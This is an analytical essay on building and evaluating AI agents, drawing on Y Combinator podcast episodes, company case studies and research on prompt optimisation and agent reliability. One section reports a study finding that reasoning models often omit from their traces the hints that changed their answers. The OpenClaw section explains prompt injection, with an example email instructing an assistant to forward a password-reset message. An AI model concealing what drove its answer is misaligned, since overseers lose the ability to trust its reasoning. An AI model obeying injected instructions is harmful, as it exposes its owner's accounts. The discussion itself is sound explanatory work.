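At these rates, hedging would be a poor way to choose which outputs a person reviews. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and it hedges at the rates found in the study, on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A reviewer who reads every hedged answer will read about 125, find about 25 of the mistakes and miss the other 75. The study measured only hedges that models produced without being asked, so an explicit instruction or a debug field may well do better, but the hosts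 reported no figures for either. Where ordinary code can detect missing information, it is safer because it doesn't depend on the model to mention the gap. For example, a program can count undated notes or detect that a payment search returned nothing.

### Metaprompting

A team can also use the complaints and corrections it collects in this way for metaprompting, or using a model to criticise and rewrite a prompt. In the simplest of several versions the hosts described, a developer tells a model that it is an expert prompt engineer, pastes in the prompt, asks for a critique and a better version, and repeats the process. One host keeps a document of disappointing outputs and ideas for improvement, then gives Gemini these notes with the original prompt and asks for specific edits. The second method is probably more useful, because it gives the model evidence of what went wrong.

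The hosts credit Tropir with the term "prompt folding", which covers two methods. In the first, a prompt generates a more specialised prompt while the product is running. For example, a classifier might read a customer's question about a refund and write instructions for handling refunds, which the agent follows before anyone has read them. In the second, a developer gives a model the existing prompt and cases where it failed, asks for a better one, and has time to test the result before using it.

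That test is easy to forget. The hosts said that repeating the critique "works surprisingly well" and did not mention checking each version against saved cases, though they discussed evals a few minutes later. A model shown one failed tractor claim could easily suggest an edit that corrects the result for that claim but causes another to fail.

Companies that need quick responses develop the prompt with a large, slow model and then, as a final step, move it to a smaller, faster one. The hosts said this is common among makers of voice agents, because callers notice a long pause. But a prompt that works on the large model may not work as well on the small one, so the last round of tests has to use the model that will answer the calls.

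*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates a disciplined version of this loop and provides controlled evidence that it works. The program runs a system on sample tasks, records what happened along with feedback on the errors, and has a model diagnose the problems and propose a new prompt. It tries the new prompt on a few tasks and keeps it only if the results improve. It also retains several prompts that do best on different tasks, so that one early success doesn't prevent it from exploring other approaches.

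The first published version of *GEPA* reported that its method beat a reinforcement learning method, which adjusts the model itself, by 10% on average and by up to 20% across four kinds of task, while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It also beat MIPROv2, then a leading automatic prompt optimiser, by more than 10%. These results support the hosts' enthusiasm, but *GEPA* needs tasks that can be scored, so a company without good evals can't use it. One host suggested that metaprompting works because the model "knows itself so well", but *GEPA* gave its model detailed evidence of failures, which is a simpler explanation for the improvement.

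### What a reasoning trace can reveal

Developers can also look for the causes of failures in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. The hosts called Gemini's traces critical debugging information. They recommended running a prompt on one example at a time, watching the trace as it appears and adjusting the prompt accordingly. For instance, a developer may see from the trace that the model counted delays over public holidays as "slow to reply", and can then add a sentence to the prompt excluding them.

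A trace can also leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of its traces, and DeepSeek R1 in only 39%. They did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a misleading hint differs from a badly written rubric. Still, a developer can't conclude from a sensible trace that nothing else affected the score.

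In YC's case, a trace might contain a long discussion of reply times and references even though the investor's famous name mostly determined the score. The developer can use the trace to find possible explanations, then test them by changing the input. If removing the name lowers the score, the name mattered, regardless of what is in the trace. The developer needs to run each version several times because scores also vary by chance.

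### YC's internal agents a year later

By May 2026 YC had moved from scoring investors to a general system of agents for its own staff. Pete Koomen, who led the work, described it in Y Combinator's *Inside YC's AI Playbook*. The work began with the finance team. Engineers would interview finance staff about a complicated procedure and then write software to carry it out. Koomen found this inefficient and wanted the finance team to be able to write its own procedures in English, as prompts.

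In Koomen's view, the breakthrough was a tool Friedman built to let agents query YC's main database, which holds records of companies, founders and financial transactions, as well as partners' notes. A partner can ask, for example, which investors have backed a space company from the last four batches, which used to take hours of database programming to answer. Friedman said he felt he was breaking the rules and released the tool quietly. The queries are read-only, so they can't alter or delete records. A mistaken query can still expose private information or return a plausible wrong answer, and a partner who doesn't read database code will have trouble noticing the error.

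The collection of tools has grown from about 20 to more than 350, and some can change records, including one that lets the finance team book journal entries in YC's accounts. Staff also share "skills", which are written instructions for recurring jobs. One skill is for writing the two-sentence company descriptions that YC teaches founders to give. A partner wrote the first version by hand. Other partners then recorded themselves correcting founders' attempts, gave the transcript to an agent and told it to improve the skill. Koomen thinks an agent using the skill now writes these descriptions better than he does, though he mentioned no blind comparison.

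YC now applies the same idea overnight, using an agent that reads all of the day's conversations between employees and YC's agents. It looks for things the agents could have done better, or information that would have helped them from the start. Friedman's debug field produced a to-do list for a developer, whereas this agent does much of the reading itself. But it can learn only from mistakes that leave some sign in the conversation, so it would miss a wrong figure that an employee accepted without comment.

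Koomen described no point at which a person must approve a revised skill or an agent's action. The human review he described is informal and happens afterwards. Every full-time employee can see everyone else's conversations with the agents, which also appear in a Slack channel. YC's staff use the channel to learn from one another, and Koomen said that its openness discourages people from looking up things they shouldn't. He considers this "reasonably effective" at protecting private information in a small organisation with a lot of trust. Colleagues may spot a bad journal entry, which an accountant can reverse, but they can't undo the disclosure of a founder's private notes.

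## Where agents worked and where they fell short, from Giga ML to OpenClaw

YC's staff can put up with an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, because they see one another's conversations and can correct it. A large company that buys an agent from a two-person startup has less reason to be patient. In three episodes, the Lightcone hosts cited Giga ML as a startup that won such a customer. It makes customer support agents, many of which talk to callers by phone, and it sold one to the delivery company Zepto.

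### Giga ML and Zepto

The hosts tell Giga ML's history in Y Combinator's *Why The Next AI Breakthroughs Will Be In Reasoning, Not Scaling*, an episode from 14 November 2024. YC funded the founders, AI engineers from the Indian Institutes of Technology, although it disliked their idea of helping Indian high-school students apply to American colleges. They switched to helping companies fine-tune open models, training them further for particular jobs. Then models became so good and cheap that few companies needed this, and the founders switched again, to customer support.

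Their first prospects turned them down. These companies already had rule-based software for simple requests, so an agent that handled only those would have given them almost nothing new. They didn't believe AI could handle the complicated requests, which took up most of their staff's time.

A host who had recently met the founders reported that Giga ML had automated 30,000 tickets a day for Zepto, work previously done by more than 1,000 people. The company's earlier system, which combined a GPT model with rules, had an error rate of about 70%. At a hackathon for YC startups, the founders switched to OpenAI's o1-preview and tested it much more thoroughly, and the error rate fell to 5%. On a group of complicated cases, accuracy rose from roughly zero to 85%.

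These are the founders' figures, passed on by their investors, and the hosts don't explain what counted as an error or whether the tickets were live. If the 5% error rate held in daily use, Zepto's customers would get about 1,500 wrong outcomes a day. In The Light Cone's *Exploring the Future of Vertical AI Agents*, recorded about a week later, a host says Giga ML had 10,000 test cases and replaced the team of a thousand. The first episode had used 10,000 as a round number for the tests any startup should write, so the later figure may not be an actual count. Neither episode gives the number of jobs Zepto cut.

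Much of the progress probably came from better models. Diode, another startup at the hackathon, had failed to get GPT-4o to choose components for circuit boards, but succeeded when it gave o1 essentially the same prompts. Voice agents had improved quickly too. On the Lightcone podcast, Taggar recalled that only six months earlier the voices sounded unrealistic and the replies came too slowly.

### The last 5 to 10%

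By May 2025, the story about Giga ML had shifted to sales. In InfoCaptor's transcript, a host describes the founders as talented engineers and "not natural sales people", who won Zepto as a customer with an impressive demonstration. The host may be Taggar, who worked with the company, but Tan also worked with it.

The demonstration impressed buyers because the agent was both accurate and fast, which is difficult on the phone. Giga ML's agent used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. More searching can improve an answer but makes the caller wait longer. After signing the contract, the founders sat with the customer's support staff and kept tuning the agent.

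The host attributed their success to how hard it is to get the last "five to 10%" right. Suppose, for example, that ten kinds of request make up 90% of a company's tickets, and 200 rare kinds make up the rest. Teaching the agent one of the common kinds raises the share of tickets it can handle by nine percentage points on average, while teaching it a rare kind adds only 0.05 points. The engineer may also never learn that a rare kind exists without watching somebody deal with it.

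That is the case for the forward-deployed engineer, who works beside the customer and adapts the software to what the customer does. Tan traced the role to the data company Palantir, whose engineers sat next to customers such as FBI agents and watched a case move through Word documents and spreadsheets. Palantir's engineers brought working software to the second meeting, when a rival would bring a long sales document. The hosts think language models have made this much easier, because two founders can put what they learned into a prompt and return the next day. They credit the same approach for HappyRobot's rise from six-figure to seven-figure freight contracts in a couple of months.

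In November 2024 Taggar apparently also concluded that a startup should look for customers who will pay a lot for the final 10%. His example in Y Combinator's episode was Camfer, whose software turns written descriptions into engineering designs. Someone designing an aircraft part can't accept the errors that a hobbyist might tolerate in a rough prototype. Taggar expected the strongest technical teams to capture most of the value, because everybody would start with the same models.

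But a good demonstration is weak evidence that a team has mastered the last 10%. An agent that fails on one ticket in ten still has a 35% chance of getting through ten random tickets without a mistake, and founders who have just heard a buyer's concerns won't choose tickets at random. A buyer would learn more by having the agent answer several hundred old tickets that the founders have never seen. On-site tuning also raises Friedman's worry again that startups will turn into consulting companies, because what a team learns from one customer's rare cases may not help with the next customer.

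### The MIT study

In August 2025 many news outlets repeated a claim from MIT that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The claim came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari for an MIT project on networks of AI agents. *95% of Enterprise AI Projects Fail (Per MIT Research)* (Krohn, 2025) quotes the report's statement that 95% of projects "are getting zero return" on an investment of $30–40 billion.

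The podcaster Rob Wiblin later criticised the report in detail. According to Wiblin (2026), the researchers conducted 52 interviews and surveyed another 153 people. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into a custom AI tool, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had used one successfully. Success required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, but the researchers did not define "marked" or "sustained". A tool that broke even counted as a failure, as did one that would start to pay for itself the following year.

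Wiblin's main objection is that the failure rate counts the four-fifths of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. Staff at more than 90% of the companies also used general tools such as ChatGPT regularly for work, but the researchers gave this little weight because it mainly raised individual productivity.

The corrected figure is also uncertain. Wiblin thinks the 5% rests on the 52 interviews alone. If so, about ten companies ran pilots and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Wiblin also overstates the result by saying that a quarter of custom tools rapidly turned a profit, because higher productivity was enough to count as success.

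The Lightcone hosts replied in October 2025. According to a summary of Y Combinator's *Good News For Startups* (2025), they accept that most corporate projects fail but blame the companies, describing outdated internal systems, feuding departments and consultants who produce "a horse designed by a committee". In the opening lines that Y Combinator published, one host adds that many engineers at these companies don't believe in AI and were delighted by the study. The hosts' best evidence is the report's own finding that the projects built in-house or with consultants, about two-thirds of the total, succeeded less often than products bought from outside vendors.

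This comparison has the same weaknesses as the 95% figure. If only about ten companies ran pilots, perhaps three or four of them bought a product. Companies may also buy products for common jobs that vendors have already mastered and build their own tools for unusual ones, which would make in-house teams look worse than they are. Wiblin points out that all four researchers were developing or selling the kind of agent technology that the report advises companies to buy from outside. The hosts have a similar interest, since YC invests in vendors.

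Wiblin reports that pilots stalled mainly because people were unwilling to adopt new tools. That fits Taggar's experience at Triplebyte, whose software threatened to replace recruiters but needed their cooperation. In the Lightcone podcast's November 2024 episode, he contrasts this with Momentic, which sells an agent for testing software. Momentic can sell directly to engineering managers because it claims to replace the whole testing team. Its customers may lose useful knowledge as a result, since the testers who object to an agent are often the ones who know which cases it will get wrong.

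By the end of 2025, Taggar was discussing "full-stack" AI startups, which offer another way around the problem. He talked about them, and about selling to Fortune 500 companies, in an interview that TBPN Digest (2025) lists under 3 December. According to TBPN's summary, these startups build AI into their own operations instead of just selling AI tools to existing firms. For example, an insurance startup of this kind would settle claims itself. It would not have to win over a customer's reluctant staff, but it would pay for every claim its agent got wrong.

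### Agents that choose their own tools

By February 2026, Taggar was describing coding agents that people trusted to make decisions, unlike the text generators of early 2023. In Y Combinator's transcript, he concludes that if agents decide how to build something, they also decide which products to build it with, so software companies will have to get agents as well as people to choose their products.

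Taggar's example was Supabase, a YC company that hosts databases. Agents often set up a Supabase database by default, and he thought this was because Supabase had the best documentation. He found it reasonable for an agent to treat good documentation as a sign of a good product. He also argued that even a 5% improvement in documentation could have a huge effect on a company's sales, because agents will make these choices far more often than people ever did.

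Tan had just seen this go wrong while building a website that needed video transcripts. Claude Code chose the first version of Whisper, a transcription model several years old, which took an hour to process a one-hour video. Tan eventually asked the search service Perplexity, which recommended Groq. Tan found Groq ten times cheaper and 200 times faster, so the same video would take 18 seconds.

Diana Hu suggested that Groq's documentation was hard for an agent to parse, while Whisper's had many more examples. If she is right, the agent followed the rule that Taggar considered reasonable and still picked the worse product. The mistake was also hard to spot because the code produced transcripts and gave the agent no error message to respond to. A test that checked only for a correct transcript would have passed, but a developer could catch the mistake with a test that also limits time and cost.

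Documentation written for agents doesn't always work either. Resend, a YC startup that sends email for other companies' software, found that ChatGPT had become one of its top three sources of new customers and rewrote its documentation for agents. But when Tan wanted to receive email through Resend, Claude Code searched the web and couldn't work out how. Tan got the answer from Perplexity and pasted it in.

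Taggar advised founders to develop a "hands on feel" for agents by using them, and to notice which tools the agents work well with and where they get stuck. A founder who sells developer tools could then look at the product from the agent's side. Tan's two stories support this advice, since Tan found both problems by building something. But personal experience won't show how common a problem is. To measure that, a company would have to give an agent the same job many times and count how often it chooses badly.

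### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Personal agents carry more risk because they act on their owner's private accounts. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as an open-source assistant for jobs such as managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders. Taggar advised against connecting it to personal email and recommended giving the agent its own email address and phone number, as one might a human assistant. It could then book a restaurant its owner had chosen, and he expected that people would soon trust it to choose the restaurant too.

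The main security worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A model receives its owner's request and a stranger's email in the same prompt and can't reliably tell which to obey. An email could, for example, tell the assistant to forward the latest password-reset message to another address. For this reason, Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, called OpenClaw the current project "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". This was a warning, and Willison reported no attack or test. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub had already given OpenClaw over 114,000 stars, which they use to mark projects they like.

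A separate email address reduces the damage an attacker can do, because the agent can't forward messages it has never received. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, since anyone who learns the address can send the agent instructions. If the agent has a payment card or access to the owner's files, those remain exposed. An owner could reduce the risk further by setting a low spending limit and approving each purchase.

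Many OpenClaw users also let their agents join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Friedman said that reading it made him feel artificial general intelligence had arrived, because the agents interacted with little or no human involvement. But according to the summary of Hard Fork's *Moltbook Mania Explained* (2026), many of the most widely shared stories about the site turned out to be fake. That makes Moltbook poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. Joining the site also exposes agents to posts by strangers, any of which could contain an injected instruction.

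Tan also raised a legal limit. People had been asking when YC would accept applications from agents, and Tan replied that agents have even less legal standing than children. A parent can sign for a child, but an agent can't sign anything, so a human has to be the "liability sink", the person who is responsible for what the agent does. In Tan's view, someone who lets an agent choose a supplier is still responsible for the contract.

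The use of agents had grown quickly by the later episodes. Supabase's chief executive, Paul Copplestone, joined Taggar, Tan and Friedman in October 2026. According to Y Combinator's notes, Supabase then had 13 million users and more than a million new databases a week, with agents behind most of its new activity. These figures support Taggar's prediction that agents would become important customers, but they don't show how many of the databases belong to software that works. A theme in the notes for both that episode and September's discussion among the four hosts is that knowing what to build now matters more than knowing how. In November's episode on Grok Bot, agents had their own identities and logins, much as Taggar had recommended for personal assistants, and a marketing team had given one its own advertising budget.

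### What a 50% success rate means

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

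OpenAI's figures for its own research work are lower. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The two organisations tested different tasks and perhaps different models, but one likely reason for the gap is that METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while OpenAI's researchers gave their agents whatever work they needed done.

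A business usually needs far more than 50%. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. With a 27-hour horizon, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5^(*t*/27), which gives these limits:

| Success rate required | Longest task the agent can take on |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 90% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
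| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

Even these limits are too high for customer support. Zepto's staff each handled about 30 tickets a day, or one every 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift, so by the formula an agent should get more than 99% of them right. Yet in the tests by researchers at Princeton and Sierra, support agents built by an expert passed 82% of conversations. Support tickets are short, and their difficulty comes from unwritten policies and missing facts, which a measure based on time doesn't capture.

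Whether a 50% success rate is useful also depends on how long the work takes to check. If a programmer can review a 27-hour piece of work in two hours, an agent that succeeds half the time saves 11.5 hours per attempt on average. Checking is already a constraint for programmers, and *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) includes the point that "the bottleneck has moved to testing". If a 16-minute support ticket takes ten minutes to check, the company loses two minutes per ticket at the same success rate. It could save those ten minutes by not checking, but then half of its customers would get the wrong answer.
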